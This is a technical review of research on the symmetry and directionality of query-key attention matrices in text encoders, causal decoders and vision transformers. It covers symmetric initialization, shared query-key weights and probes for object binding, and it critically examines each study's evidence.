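Released models differ in size, training text, position encoding and number of key heads, so a survey of them can't isolate the effect of the training objective. Saponati and colleagues therefore trained one BERT architecture as an encoder and as a decoder. They also tested whether encoders learn faster if their query-key matrices M start out symmetric. Other researchers have kept M symmetric throughout training in text encoders, image models and causal decoders.

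### The same architecture as encoder and decoder

The comparison uses the 12-layer BERT-base architecture in two modes. In encoder mode, the model is trained to predict masked tokens, with 15% of each text hidden, and in decoder mode it is trained to predict the next token. Both modes use the same kind of position vectors, separate key weights for every head, and 200,000 steps of AdamW with an effective batch size of 256 texts.

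Saponati and colleagues ran the comparison on three datasets. Wikipedia has 6.46 million samples; Jigsaw, comments from a contest on detecting toxic language, has 159,000; and Red Pajama, a collection of web text, has about 5.12 billion. Each run processes 51.2 million texts. If each sample counts as one text, a run covers Jigsaw about 320 times and Wikipedia about 8 times, but only 1% of Red Pajama.

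The symmetry score s and the directionality score d both start near 0 because the initial weights are random. On all three datasets, the encoder becomes more symmetric and less directional than the decoder. Saponati and colleagues plot these scores but do not tabulate them. They describe the differences in directionality as less significant on Jigsaw and Red Pajama than on Wikipedia.

In the encoder, late layers become more symmetric than early ones and stabilize sooner. In the decoder, most layers stay close to non-symmetric, but the middle layers develop strong skew-symmetric parts. Directionality is higher in late layers in both modes, and the increase is much larger in the decoder.

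The skew-symmetric middle layers go beyond what the theory of Saponati and colleagues predicts, since one-way links alone would leave s near 0, but position vectors can make s negative. Suppose two entries of the vector at position i are cos(ωi) and sin(ωi), and the part of a head's matrix that acts on them has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The raw score of position i for position j is then sin(ω(i − j)). For nearby tokens, this is positive if j comes earlier and negative if it comes later. The matrix is skew-symmetric, with s = −1. Under a causal mask, the negative scores for later tokens have no effect, so a decoder could learn such a head to look back a certain distance without any drawback.

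These runs are better evidence about the effects of training than the survey is, because they compare models with the same architecture and dataset. In the survey, BERT and GPT-2 differ in training text and in the placement of layer normalisation, and the newest decoders share key heads. The result for directionality, d, matters most, because the survey found no clear difference in it between the encoder and decoder halves of T5. With the architecture fixed, decoder training does produce more column dominance, although the proof offered for this fails.

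### Mask and objective still change together

The two modes differ in both attention mask and training objective, so we can't tell from these runs which difference matters. A third run could combine the causal mask with masked-token training, with the model filling each gap from only the words before it. The derivation by Saponati and colleagues depends on which tokens are available for each prediction, so it implies a low s for this model. A high s would suggest that something else in masked-token training raises it. Next-token prediction needs the causal mask, so there is no fourth combination to test.

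Masked-token training differs from next-token prediction in other ways that could affect s. Gradient terms between two placeholders for hidden tokens are symmetric, so some of the encoder's symmetry could involve the placeholder rather than words. The encoder also makes predictions at 15% of positions and the decoder at nearly all of them, so the decoder receives six or seven times as many error signals from the same number of texts. The decoder's lower symmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of training.

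Saponati and colleagues plot the spread across layers, not across repeated runs with different random weights. The gap in symmetry is still unlikely to be due to chance, because three datasets agree on it. The smaller differences in d could more easily be due to chance.

### Starting with equal query and key weights

If encoders end up with partly symmetric query-key matrices, starting with symmetric ones might shorten training. Saponati and colleagues tested this by drawing random query weights W_q and setting the key weights W_k equal to them in every layer. The two were then free to diverge during training. Besides the 12-layer model, they trained a smaller one with 4 layers, 4 heads per layer and 256 entries in each token's vector.

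Speed-up is the share of training epochs that the symmetric start saves. A speed-up of 73% means that the symmetrically initialized model reached the ordinary model's final loss after 27% of the epochs. The 24-layer result comes from Saponati and colleagues' project page, which gives the speed-up as 34% in its table but 44% in its text.

| Encoder | Dataset | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
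|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |
| 24 layers | Red Pajama | 0.209 | 0.189 | 34% or 44% |

Symmetric initialization gave a lower final loss in six of the seven comparisons. The gains were large for the small model on Wikipedia and Red Pajama and modest elsewhere. For the 12-layer model on Wikipedia, the final loss was only 0.009 lower. This still counts as a 20% speed-up because loss curves flatten towards the end of training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to many steps. With one loss per condition, a difference of 0.009 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

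The absolute losses are puzzling. A loss of 0.256 would mean that the model gave the correct hidden token a probability of about 0.77 (geometric mean), whereas the original BERT-base gave it only about 0.25. Saponati and colleagues may have averaged their losses in an unusual way, so the table is more reliable for judging the effect of symmetric initialization than for judging how well these models predict.

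#### What remains of the initial symmetry

During training, symmetry scores fall from 1 in models with symmetric initialization and rise from 0 in models with ordinary initialization, but the symmetrically initialized models are still more symmetric at the end. The gap between early and late layers also narrows.

Part of the final symmetry may be left over from the initial weights. AdamW's weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, but with a decay setting of 0.01 and a learning rate that falls linearly from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 0, 200,000 steps shrink the initial weights by only about 5%. Anything the gradients do not overwrite stays in M. The final s therefore depends on the initial weights as well as the objective, and a random start would pull it towards 0 in both encoders and decoders.

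#### Symmetry and similarity at the start

Equal weights also make M favour similar tokens. If W_k = W_q, then M = W_qW_qᵀ and the raw score is

xᵀMy = (W_qᵀx) · (W_qᵀy).

Each token's score with itself is the squared length of its query, so it is never negative. The weighted singular-vector cosine is 1, compared with about 0 for independent random weights. The experiment therefore changes two properties of M at once, and either could have caused the faster learning.

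A token's preference for itself can be strong from the first training step. BERT's standard implementation initialises weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a head of the 12-layer model, a normalised token's score with itself then averages about 2.5 after division by √d_h. Scores between unrelated tokens average 0, so a token's attention weight on itself is about 12 times its weight on a typical unrelated token. In the 4-layer model, the score is 0.8 and the ratio about 2.3. The gains were mostly larger in this smaller model, so the strength of the initial preference can't fully explain them, although the two models also differ in depth and width.

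An early preference for similarity could help less directly. Once the model has learned similar position vectors for neighbouring positions, a head that matches similar vectors attends to neighbouring words without further training. Nearby words usually help predict a masked word, so such a head would be useful early in training.

Initializing with W_k = −W_q instead of W_k = W_q would separate symmetry from attraction between similar tokens. M would be just as symmetric, but it would lower the attention scores between similar tokens instead of raising them. If symmetry itself speeds up learning, both initializations should work equally well. Other simple initializations cover the remaining combinations of the two properties. The table assumes that a head's query directions are perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true of random weights in a large model.

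| Initial key weights | s | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of W_q | About 0 | About 0 |
| W_q | 1 | 1 |
| −W_q | 1 | −1 |
| W_q with the sign of half its columns reversed | 1 | 0 |
| W_q with its columns rotated in pairs by 45° | 0 | 0.71 |
| W_q with its columns rotated in pairs by 90° | −1 | 0 |

The loss comparison includes only the first two. The appendix by Saponati and colleagues also describes skew-symmetric initialization, and penalties that push M towards symmetry or skew-symmetry during training, but gives no results for either. Skew-symmetric initialization would not settle the question on its own, because it removes the preference for similarity as well as the symmetry.

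In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023), Trockman and Kolter initialized the product of the query and key weights close to the identity matrix, imitating trained vision transformers. This improved training, especially on small image datasets. Saponati and colleagues treat the method as a special case of their own because the identity is symmetric. But the identity is also the clearest example of a matrix that favours similar tokens, so the result supports either explanation, symmetry or similarity.

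Trockman and Kolter also initialized the product of the value and output weights close to minus the identity, so some of the improvement may have come from changing what heads copied between tokens rather than where they attended. Saponati and colleagues attribute the negative diagonal that inspired this choice to the query-key matrices, but a negative diagonal there would be a poor reason to initialize those matrices near the identity.

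### Encoders that stay symmetric

A symmetric start leaves the model free to abandon symmetry. Courtois, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models*, tested what happens without this freedom. They trained encoders that use the same weights for queries and keys throughout, so that every M is perfectly symmetric. They compared these with ordinary encoders and with a "pairwise" design that uses

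M = W_qSW_qᵀ.

Here S is a small learned matrix for each head, 64 × 64 in BERT-base. Queries and keys draw on the same 64 directions of the token space, but S can link any of them to any other. M is symmetric only if S is, and training does not enforce this, although the paper calls the design symmetric.

Courtois and colleagues trained all the models for 200,000 steps on web text from the OSCAR collection, with 15% of tokens hidden. They then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and averaged the scores over five trials. CoLA, one of these tasks, requires judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

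| Base-size encoder | Parameters | End of the initial plateau | GLUE average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queries and keys | 109.5 million | Step 25,000 | 78.74 | 44.35 |
| Shared queries and keys | 102.4 million | Step 13,500 | 74.82 | 35.22 |
| Pairwise | 103.0 million | Step 12,000 | 79.36 | 46.91 |

The model with shared weights learned faster at first, but its loss settled about 0.1 above the others', and its GLUE average was 4 points lower than the ordinary model's. The gap was 3 points for a smaller version. In both sizes, scores fell most on grammatical judgement, while they fell about a point on tasks such as recognising duplicate questions.

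Courtois and colleagues conclude that symmetry is not a desirable property of attention. They rule out a lack of parameters as the cause of the shared model's worse performance, because the pairwise model does much better with only about 0.6% more parameters. The comparison also rules out the restriction of queries and keys to the same directions, because both models have it.

The conclusion about symmetry itself is less secure. Sharing the weights fixes S to the identity, which makes every head symmetric but also forces it to favour similar tokens. A symmetric S with some negative eigenvalues would keep M symmetric while allowing heads to repel similar tokens or link perpendicular ones. Courtois and colleagues did not train models with such an S, so the harm to their models may have come from the forced preference for similar tokens rather than from symmetry.

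*Does Self-Attention Need Separate Weights in Transformers?* (2024) describes a design with this greater freedom. It computes queries and keys from one shared matrix W_s and scales each output entry separately, with diagonal matrices D_q for queries and D_k for keys. This gives

M = W_sD_qD_kW_sᵀ,

which is always symmetric, because the product of two diagonal matrices is diagonal. If an entry of D_q and the matching entry of D_k have opposite signs, the head repels similar tokens along that direction. Any symmetric M of the head's rank can take this form. The design also derives the values from W_s, however, so a test of symmetry alone would need to restore separate value weights.

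The results of Courtois and colleagues are also relevant to the speed-ups from a symmetric start. Their pairwise model left the plateau even sooner than the model with shared weights. If S started out random, the pairwise model's M was not initially symmetric and did not tend to give similar tokens higher scores. The model could still benefit from queries and keys using the same directions, as they also do with a symmetric start. Courtois and colleagues suggest that shared weights also help because they receive gradients from both queries and keys, which acts somewhat like doubling the learning rate. This would not apply to a model whose query and key weights are separate after the first step.

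Leaving the plateau earlier does not seem to save enough steps to explain all of the speed-up. Leaving at step 13,500 instead of 25,000 saves 11,500 steps, or about 6% of a 200,000-step run. Saponati and colleagues reported speed-ups of 20% on Wikipedia and 35% on Red Pajama for the 12-layer model. But they used half the peak learning rate, which may have lengthened the plateau.

When symmetry is not imposed, BERT-base reaches a median s of about 0.5, well short of full symmetry. The GLUE results suggest that the asymmetric part of the matrices is of some use in an encoder. Encoder training can favour symmetry on average and still produce some heads that work better without it.

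### Lists and images

In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026) studied shared queries and keys on a wider range of tasks. They trained small bidirectional models to reverse a list of digits, sort it, swap its halves, copy it, or subtract each digit from 9. The figures are accuracies averaged over several model sizes and list lengths.

| Task | Separate queries and keys | Shared queries and keys |
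|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 0.529 | 0.475 |
| Exchange halves | 0.524 | 0.471 |
| Sort | 0.753 | 0.691 |
| Subtract from 9 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Copy | 0.991 | 0.994 |

Kayyam and colleagues attribute the losses to symmetry and suggest that sequential tasks benefit from some asymmetry. But reversing a list is a symmetric task. Reversing a list of ten digits swaps the digits at positions 1 and 10, so each position needs the digit at the other. Exchanging the list's halves links positions 1 and 6 in the same way. A symmetric M can express these links perfectly, as the two-way link matrix does.

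Shared weights can't express the attention patterns for reversal and exchange as cleanly. To make position 1 attend to position 10, the model has to give both positions similar queries. Position 1 then scores about as high with itself as with position 10 and divides its attention between them. Copying and subtracting need only the digit at the same position, so self-attention at that position does no harm and the accuracies are almost unchanged. At least for reversal and exchange, the results are more consistent with too much similarity between positions than with a lack of direction.

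Kayyam and colleagues also found that shared weights produce large scores on the diagonal, so each token attends strongly to itself. Dividing the diagonal values or adjusting the softmax temperature did not consistently improve results. Adding a learned combination of fixed position patterns to the scores raised average accuracy on the lists from 0.724 to 0.761, slightly above the ordinary models' 0.758. They designed this addition to break the symmetry, but it also lets a distant position outscore the token itself.

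On images, sharing raised accuracy from 0.700 to 0.715 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.430 to 0.447 on CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled photographs, and from 0.331 to 0.339 on the harder TinyImageNet. It lowered accuracy by only 0.001 on two sets of simpler greyscale images. The position patterns, which had helped with lists, lowered accuracy on both CIFAR sets.

These results help assess the token-similarity reading, because sharing query and key weights makes every head score tokens by similarity. Pan and colleagues found that late layers in many image models tend to favour dissimilar tokens. Heads with shared weights have little scope to do this, since another token can outscore the query token only if its key is longer. Yet the shared-weight models classified small images as well as ordinary models did. Attention to dissimilar tokens may help in larger models or with more complex scenes,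 but the models did not need it in these experiments.

### Causal decoders with shared queries and keys

A decoder with shared queries and keys has symmetric raw scores, but it still attends in one direction because the causal mask removes every later token. For example, suppose the queries in a previous-token head all have the same length and are similar at neighbouring positions but dissimilar at distant ones. The token at position 5 then gives equal scores to positions 4 and 6. The mask removes position 6, so position 4 receives the most weight of any token other than position 5 itself.

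The remaining obstacle is position 5 itself, which scores even higher. If tokens cannot attend to themselves, a perfectly symmetric M can produce a head that always attends to the previous token. In a bidirectional encoder, a head with the same matrix would attend equally in both directions.

Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya used this design in *Reformer* (2020), a transformer for very long sequences. Reformer saves computation by grouping tokens with similar vectors and comparing them only within each group, which requires queries and keys to be the same kind of vector. It therefore uses the same weights for both. It also scales the keys to length 1 and lets a token attend to itself only when it has nothing else to attend to. The two raw scores between a pair of tokens always have the same sign, but the scaling can make them differ in size.

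Kitaev and colleagues compared shared and separate query and key weights in otherwise ordinary attention. Their three-layer models either predicted Wikipedia text character by character or generated small images. The models with shared weights did no worse on either task and learned slightly faster on the text.

Tsai and colleagues reached a similar result in *Transformer Dissection* (2019) by interpreting the exponentiated attention score as a kernel, a function that measures how alike two inputs are. Kernels are usually symmetric, but separate query and key weights make this one asymmetric. They proposed a version that multiplies a symmetric kernel for content by a symmetric kernel for position, and it performed competitively in translation and next-word prediction.

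Kayyam and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for larger models. They trained causal language models with 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters on about 10 billion tokens, and they identify shared queries and keys as the variant that fails, because it "breaks attention directionality". They report that sharing keys and values preserves quality much better.

Kayyam and colleagues did not try their position patterns on causal models because, they argue, the mask already makes attention asymmetric and symmetric scores are not a real problem there. If that is right, it fits poorly with their explanation of the failure, which needs another cause. A good candidate is that tokens attend too much to themselves, which affects decoders as much as encoders. The language models in their paper are also far larger than the three-layer models in the *Reformer* comparison, so a drop in performance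 that is invisible at small scale may become clear in them. Training a large decoder with shared weights, with and without the ban on tokens attending to themselves, would help decide between these explanations.

The claim that causal decoders need a directional M is therefore weaker than it looks from the survey. Small decoders can do without one because the mask supplies the direction. Ordinary decoders may be asymmetric mostly because nothing pushes them towards symmetry. This agrees with Jamil and Kapadia's finding that GPT-2 Large depends more on the symmetric parts of its matrices than on the skew-symmetric parts.

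Direction in M can still be useful for word content. If it helps for "is" to attend to an earlier "France", shared weights also make "France" attend to an earlier "is", whether or not that helps. A larger model probably has more such one-way links to store, and would lose more if it had to store each in both directions.

*Reformer* also shows that a causal language model can work when every head compares tokens by similarity. Its heads do so by construction, because queries and keys share the weights that determine which features are matched. This doesn't show that decoders with separate query and key weights learn to do the same.

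### Matched pairs and converted decoders

The Ettin suite (2025) allows a larger version of the comparison between encoder and decoder mode. It contains pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and the models in each pair share an architecture and training data. They follow ModernBERT's design, including rotary position encoding, so they could show whether ModernBERT's low symmetry score is typical of newer encoders. If the Ettin encoders also scored close to their matching decoders, the gap between BERT and GPT-2 would seem to come from older position schemes. If the scores within pairs clearly differed, training would again seem to be the main explanation.

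Ettin also includes some encoders that were trained further with next-token prediction and some decoders that were trained further with masked-token prediction. Tracking s through this second stage would show whether changing the mask and objective can reverse the structure of M, or whether the first stage has a lasting effect, as the symmetric initializations did.

LLM2Vec (2024) converts causal models into bidirectional encoders. It removes the causal mask, trains the model briefly to fill in hidden tokens, and then trains it to produce useful vectors for whole texts. The training only adds small low-rank corrections to the weights, which limits how far M can move. A converted model with a low s could therefore be a good encoder, but it wouldn't show what value of s full bidirectional training would produce.

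Removing the causal mask lets earlier tokens attend to later ones, using raw scores that had no effect on the loss during next-token training. LLM2Vec found that doing this without further training considerably damaged the text representations of LLaMA-2-7B, but damaged those of Mistral-7B much less. The paper speculates that Mistral had received some bidirectional training.

Going by the symmetry scores, one would have expected the reverse. A symmetric M gives a pair of tokens the same score whichever one is the query, so a more symmetric model might be expected to cope better without a mask. Yet LLaMA2-7B has a median s of 0.12 in the survey, and Mistral-7B has a score of 0.00. Mistral's figure may be wrong because of its shared key heads. If it is right, symmetry in the weights is a poor guide to how well a causal model can use later tokens.

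## Studies of attention heads in image models

The token-similarity interpretation comes from research on image models, but it fits only some of their heads. The tendency to attend to similar patches varies with depth and training objective, even with the same attention mask. For example, SimMIM's late layers attend more to similar patches than to dissimilar ones, but not after the model is retrained to classify images.

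### Attention within and between objects

Pan and colleagues examined 16 vision transformers from six families. The original ViT models learn from labelled images, and DeiT also learns from a teacher model's outputs. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and DINO learns to match a second network's output. SimMIM reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches, while I-JEPA predicts abstract representations of hidden regions.

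The first experiment used the Odd-One-Out dataset. Each of its 2,001 images shows a group of similar objects, the distractors, and one object that differs from them, the target. Pan and colleagues chose one patch on the target and one on a distractor. For every head, they measured how much of each patch's attention fell on the target, the distractors and the background. They then averaged the results into three figures per layer, for attention to the same objects, to different objects and to the background. The figure for the same objects includes attention from one distractor to another as well as attention within a single object.

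In most models, attention to the same objects dominates in early layers, and attention to different objects and the background gradually grows with depth. SimMIM shows the opposite trend, with more attention to the same objects in later layers, but this trend disappears after fine-tuning on classification.

Object size affects how to read these figures. Suppose the target covers 5% of an image, the distractors 25% and the background 70%. If a head spreads its attention evenly, 5% of a target patch's attention goes to the target and 25% of a distractor patch's attention goes to the distractors, so attention to the same objects averages 15%. Attention to different objects also averages 15%, because the target patch's attention to the distractors is 25% and the distractor patch's attention to the target is 5%. The background receives 70%.

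If a head attends more to the same objects than to different ones, it is biased towards similar objects or nearby patches. Growing attention to the background is weaker evidence for contextualization, the idea that tokens gain from attending to unlike tokens, because a head that becomes less selective also moves towards 15% attention to the same objects, 15% to different objects and 70% to the background. Some background patches may also be attention sinks.

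A patch's neighbours usually lie on the same object, so a head that attends only to adjacent patches would score well on measures of attention within the same object without comparing what the patches show.

### Singular modes from early to late layers

Pan and colleagues also decomposed each head's query-key matrix M into singular modes and calculated the weighted singular-vector cosine. This cosine is high in early layers and tends to fall with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. In several models, it rises again in the last few layers.

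| Model | Training | Rise in the last few layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, except the huge models | Image labels | No |
| Huge ViT models | Image labels | Yes |
| DeiT | Image labels and a teacher model | Yes |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | No |
| DINO | Matching a second network's output | Yes |
| SimMIM before fine-tuning | Reconstructing hidden patches | Yes |
| SimMIM after fine-tuning | Classification added | No |
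| I-JEPA encoder | Predicting representations of hidden regions | No |

One sentence in the paper's list of contributions describes the late change in some self-supervised models as a turn towards dissimilar tokens. The paper's analysis of the cosines instead describes a turn towards similar tokens, and the SimMIM result agrees with that analysis.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers reflect the training task most strongly. Reconstructing a hidden patch requires consistency with similar patches, whereas classification requires information from different parts of a scene. The best evidence comes from SimMIM, because the comparison before and after fine-tuning keeps the architecture and starting weights the same. The attention on test images and the cosines in the weights change in the same direction.

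The explanation fits the other models less well. The late rise appears in the huge ViT models, which learn from labels, but not in the I-JEPA encoder, which learns without them. Pan and colleagues point out that I-JEPA's representations work very well for classification, so the encoder may behave like a classifier. They also find high cosines throughout I-JEPA's predictor, a separate transformer that makes the predictions during training. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

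In some models, the last layer is also poorly suited to studying how training affects attention between patches. DINO and the original ViT compute their training loss from only the class token's final state, so the last layer's patch outputs don't affect the loss. That layer's query weights are therefore trained only through the class token. The patches still serve as keys, so training adjusts M for the class token's attention to patches, and attention between patches in that layer is a by-product.

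#### A component shared by all tokens

Token vectors in transformers tend to point in similar directions, even when they come from different images. Pan and colleagues found this in all their models. When they subtracted the average cosine between tokens from the cosines of the singular modes, the trend with depth remained, but the preference for similar tokens weakened.

It isn't clear that this subtraction is the right correction. If all tokens share a component m, we can write the query token as x = m + x′ and the key token as y = m + y′. The raw score is then

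xᵀMy = xᵀMm + mᵀMy′ + x′ᵀMy′.

The first term is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The second raises or lowers a key's score by the same amount for every query, as in an attention sink. Only the third compares the parts specific to each token. A shared component can therefore make tokens look similar without making the head attend to similar tokens. Removing the shared component m from the tokens and measuring attention with the third term alone would better test whether the head attends to similar tokens.

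### What the modes connect

To see what each mode responds to, Pan and colleagues searched the ImageNet validation set for the images that activated it most strongly. They projected the patches onto the mode's query and key directions and displayed the results in two colours.

In early layers, the directions usually respond to colours or textures, and sometimes to positions. Later directions can represent object parts or whole objects. Pan and colleagues give these examples from a base-size DINO model:

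| Layer, head and mode | Query side | Key side |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | Animal face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
| 7, 7, 9 | Lower part of a car | Upper part of the car and wheels |
| 8, 9, 2 | Fish or another object in someone's hand | The person |
| 10, 10, 1 | Background | Food |

Pan and colleagues suggest that attending to the person could give the fish patches the information that someone is holding the fish. The example shows how a token could benefit from information that similar tokens lack. Pan and colleagues did not remove the mode and measure the effect, so the example doesn't show that the model uses the information this way. The method also selects the images that fit a mode best, so the examples are better evidence of what a mode can connect than of what it connects in a typical image.

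Pan and colleagues also ran a test on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with outlined objects. For each mode, they took the five images with the strongest attention and found which object responded most, relative to its area, on the query side and on the key side. The object was more often the same on both sides in early layers than in late ones, although the models varied considerably. This result supports the trend with depth without relying on the cosine between the directions.

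Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how training produces the differences between models and that they leave out the value weights. Omitting the value weights matters for the claim about grouping, because attention between similar tokens would not make their representations more alike if the head copied only information that differed between them.

### Symmetric matrices that connect dissimilar patches

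Attention to dissimilar patches is compatible with the symmetry of bidirectional image models such as BEiT, whose symmetry scores s range from 0.26 to 0.40. The score measures whether links between tokens work in both directions, not whether the linked tokens are similar.

In the food example, if background patches attend to food and food patches attend equally strongly to the background, the pair of links is symmetric even though it connects dissimilar things. Both modes have a cosine near 0. If such mutual pairs make up a third of a matrix's squared norm and unrelated one-way links make up the rest, the matrix has s = 0.33, in the middle of BEiT's range, and a weighted cosine of 0.

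A perfectly symmetric matrix can also have a weighted cosine of 0 if its attraction and repulsion balance, as in diag(1, −1). The fall in the cosine with depth therefore does not imply that late layers become less symmetric.

Pan and colleagues did not measure BEiT's cosines. Calculating both scores for every head in the same models would show which kind of symmetry they have. Searching each head for mirrored modes, such as food attending to background, would identify mutual links directly.

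*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* shows how easily mutual association can be confused with similarity. It weakens strong singular modes in models that describe images, so that they invent fewer objects, and separates M into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts to locate the cause. It describes the symmetric part as capturing "mutual content-similarity patterns", but mutual associations need not be between similar objects. For example, a learned mutual association between tables and chairs would belong to the symmetric part, and could lead a model to report a chair that isn't there.

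### Separating position from content

A high cosine in an early layer could mean that patches attend to similar colours or merely to nearby positions. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates these possibilities by dividing each token vector into three parts:

- The overall mean is the average over all images and positions in a layer.
- The position part is the average over all images at one position, minus the overall mean.
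- The content part is whatever remains for that patch in that image.

The method then projects each part onto the query and key directions of the singular modes. This shows whether a mode mainly compares content with content, position with position, or content with position. The paper's formula for rebuilding the raw scores pairs each part only with itself, so it omits the mixed pairs needed for an exact reconstruction. The measurements include those pairs.

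The study uses 5,000 ImageNet images to compare a base-size ViT trained on labels with a model of the same size from DINOv2, a later version of DINO. Each model has 12 layers, with 12 heads per layer and 64 modes per head, or 9,216 modes in total.

Content-content interactions have the largest share of the energy, the study's measure of how strongly each mode responds, followed by content-position interactions. DINOv2 has more energy in content-position interactions than the supervised model in every layer, and its interactions are spread over more modes. Most modes specialise in one kind of interaction, as do whole heads. These results make it unlikely that the semantic patterns Pan and colleagues found in late layers are merely effects of position.

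A linear classifier can still identify a patch's position almost perfectly from the early layers of both models. Its accuracy falls to about 20% in the deepest layers, or about 40 to 50 times chance for grids of 196 or 256 patches. DINOv2 retains more position information through layers 5 to 8. The same classifier performs at chance on the content part, as intended.

The separation is less complete than this check suggests. If photographs usually show the sky at the top, the average vector for the top row includes some information about sky, which the method assigns to position. Subtracting averages also does not remove every dependence on position, since the content part may vary more in the centre of an image than at its edge, and a linear classifier could miss this difference.

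Some of the measured energy has no effect on attention. As with the shared component m, the softmax cancels the overall mean's contribution on the key side but not on the query side. The study reports only the average of the two directions, which combines a contribution that cancels with one that affects attention. The average also doesn't show whether content in the query is matched with position in the key or the reverse, which would be useful for studying directional matrices.

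#### Modes that repel similar patches

The decomposition shows the same trend with depth that Pan and colleagues found. In both models, query and key directions are closely aligned in early layers and nearly perpendicular in deep ones. The supervised model also has modes with negative cosines, which reduce attention between similar patches, whereas DINOv2's modes stay closer to perpendicular.

The paper describes the supervised model's modes as highly aligned and nearly symmetric in one place, and as concentrated at negative alignment in another. Both descriptions can be true if the first ignores the sign of the alignment, since a mode that lowers attention between similar tokens can be as symmetric as one that raises it. The supervised model could therefore have more symmetric matrices than DINOv2 and still attend less to similar patches.

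High content energy alone does not distinguish attraction from repulsion, because the measure squares each contribution. A head that connects dogs with dogs and a head that connects dogs with grass both count as comparing content with content. Calculating the cosines separately for content and position modes would show how much of the early preference for similar tokens concerns what the patches contain.

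### Probes for object binding

Image models may know which patches belong together even if their heads don't attend mainly within objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. Their main probe receives the vectors x and y of two patches from the same image and estimates the probability that both lie on one object as

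σ(xᵀWy + b),

where σ here is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and W is a learned symmetric matrix. Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K. About 72.6% of patch pairs lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | Best accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" | Relative depth of best layer |
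|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 points | 0.77 |
| ViT-Large trained on labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
| CLIP, large | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
| MAE, large | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |

The probe makes about 64% fewer errors than always answering "different" for DINOv2-Large, but only 14% fewer for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. The comparison somewhat favours DINOv2, because Li and colleagues enlarged the images for CLIP and cut them into several crops to match DINOv2's grid of patches. Patches in different crops could not exchange information.

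Like MAE, SimMIM reconstructs hidden patches, and its late layers favour similar patches. Similar texture or colour may be enough for reconstruction, even if the model does not clearly represent which patches form an object. Running the probe on SimMIM would test this, since the two models differ in other ways and MAE's result may not apply to SimMIM.

#### What the probe matrix measures

The probe also shows why a symmetric matrix need not measure similarity. "Same object" is a symmetric relation, so Li and colleagues force W to be symmetric, but they allow it both positive and negative eigenvalues. They describe the different signs as an asymmetry between queries and keys like the one in attention. Negative eigenvalues can cause repulsion, but W still gives two patches the same score in either order.

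They also conclude that the probe finds structure beyond ordinary similarity, because it beats probes that use only the cosine or dot product of two patches. These simpler probes are at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues train only a bias b, and the printed formula gives a lower probability to more similar patches:

σ(−cosine + b).

Even with the sign corrected, the probe would need a learned scale, because cosines vary too little. For its predictions to match the 27% of pairs that lie on the same object, b must be about −1 minus the average cosine. The probe would then predict "same" only when two patches have a cosine at least about 1 above average, so it would almost always predict "different".

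A better comparison is the baseline that learns a threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings, which reaches 77.2%. The full probe reaches 90.2%, 13 points higher, which supports the claim that DINOv2 stores information about objects in particular combinations of features rather than in overall similarity.

#### From stored information to attention

The 2026 paper *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* mentions these probes alongside studies of query-key matrices and describes them as working in the query-key space. The probes have a similar form, but Li and colleagues train their own matrix on the patch vectors, so a probe can succeed with information that no head uses to compute its attention weights.

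To look for such use, Li and colleagues compared the probe's scores in one layer with attention weights in the next, on a test image with two identical cars and a boat. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so a linear relation with the probe's scores accounts for only about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. In later layers, some background patches received high attention although the probe classified them as part of a different object from the query. Li and colleagues suspect that the model reuses these patches for internal computation. If so, some of the late attention to background that Pan and colleagues measured may be largely unrelated to scene context.

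The information about objects also changes with depth. On a test image with three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat, the probe groups by surface appearance in early layers and separates individual objects in middle layers. In late layers, the cars merge into one class. A late head that attends to similar tokens could therefore connect two different cars, grouping by category rather than by object.

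In another experiment, Li and colleagues randomly exchanged the part of each patch vector that the probe uses. This lowered the accuracy of separating individual objects, measured by the overlap between predicted and true outlines, from 35.1 to 28.2 and raised DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. Exchanging an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors might also cause damage, so comparing the two would strengthen the result. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

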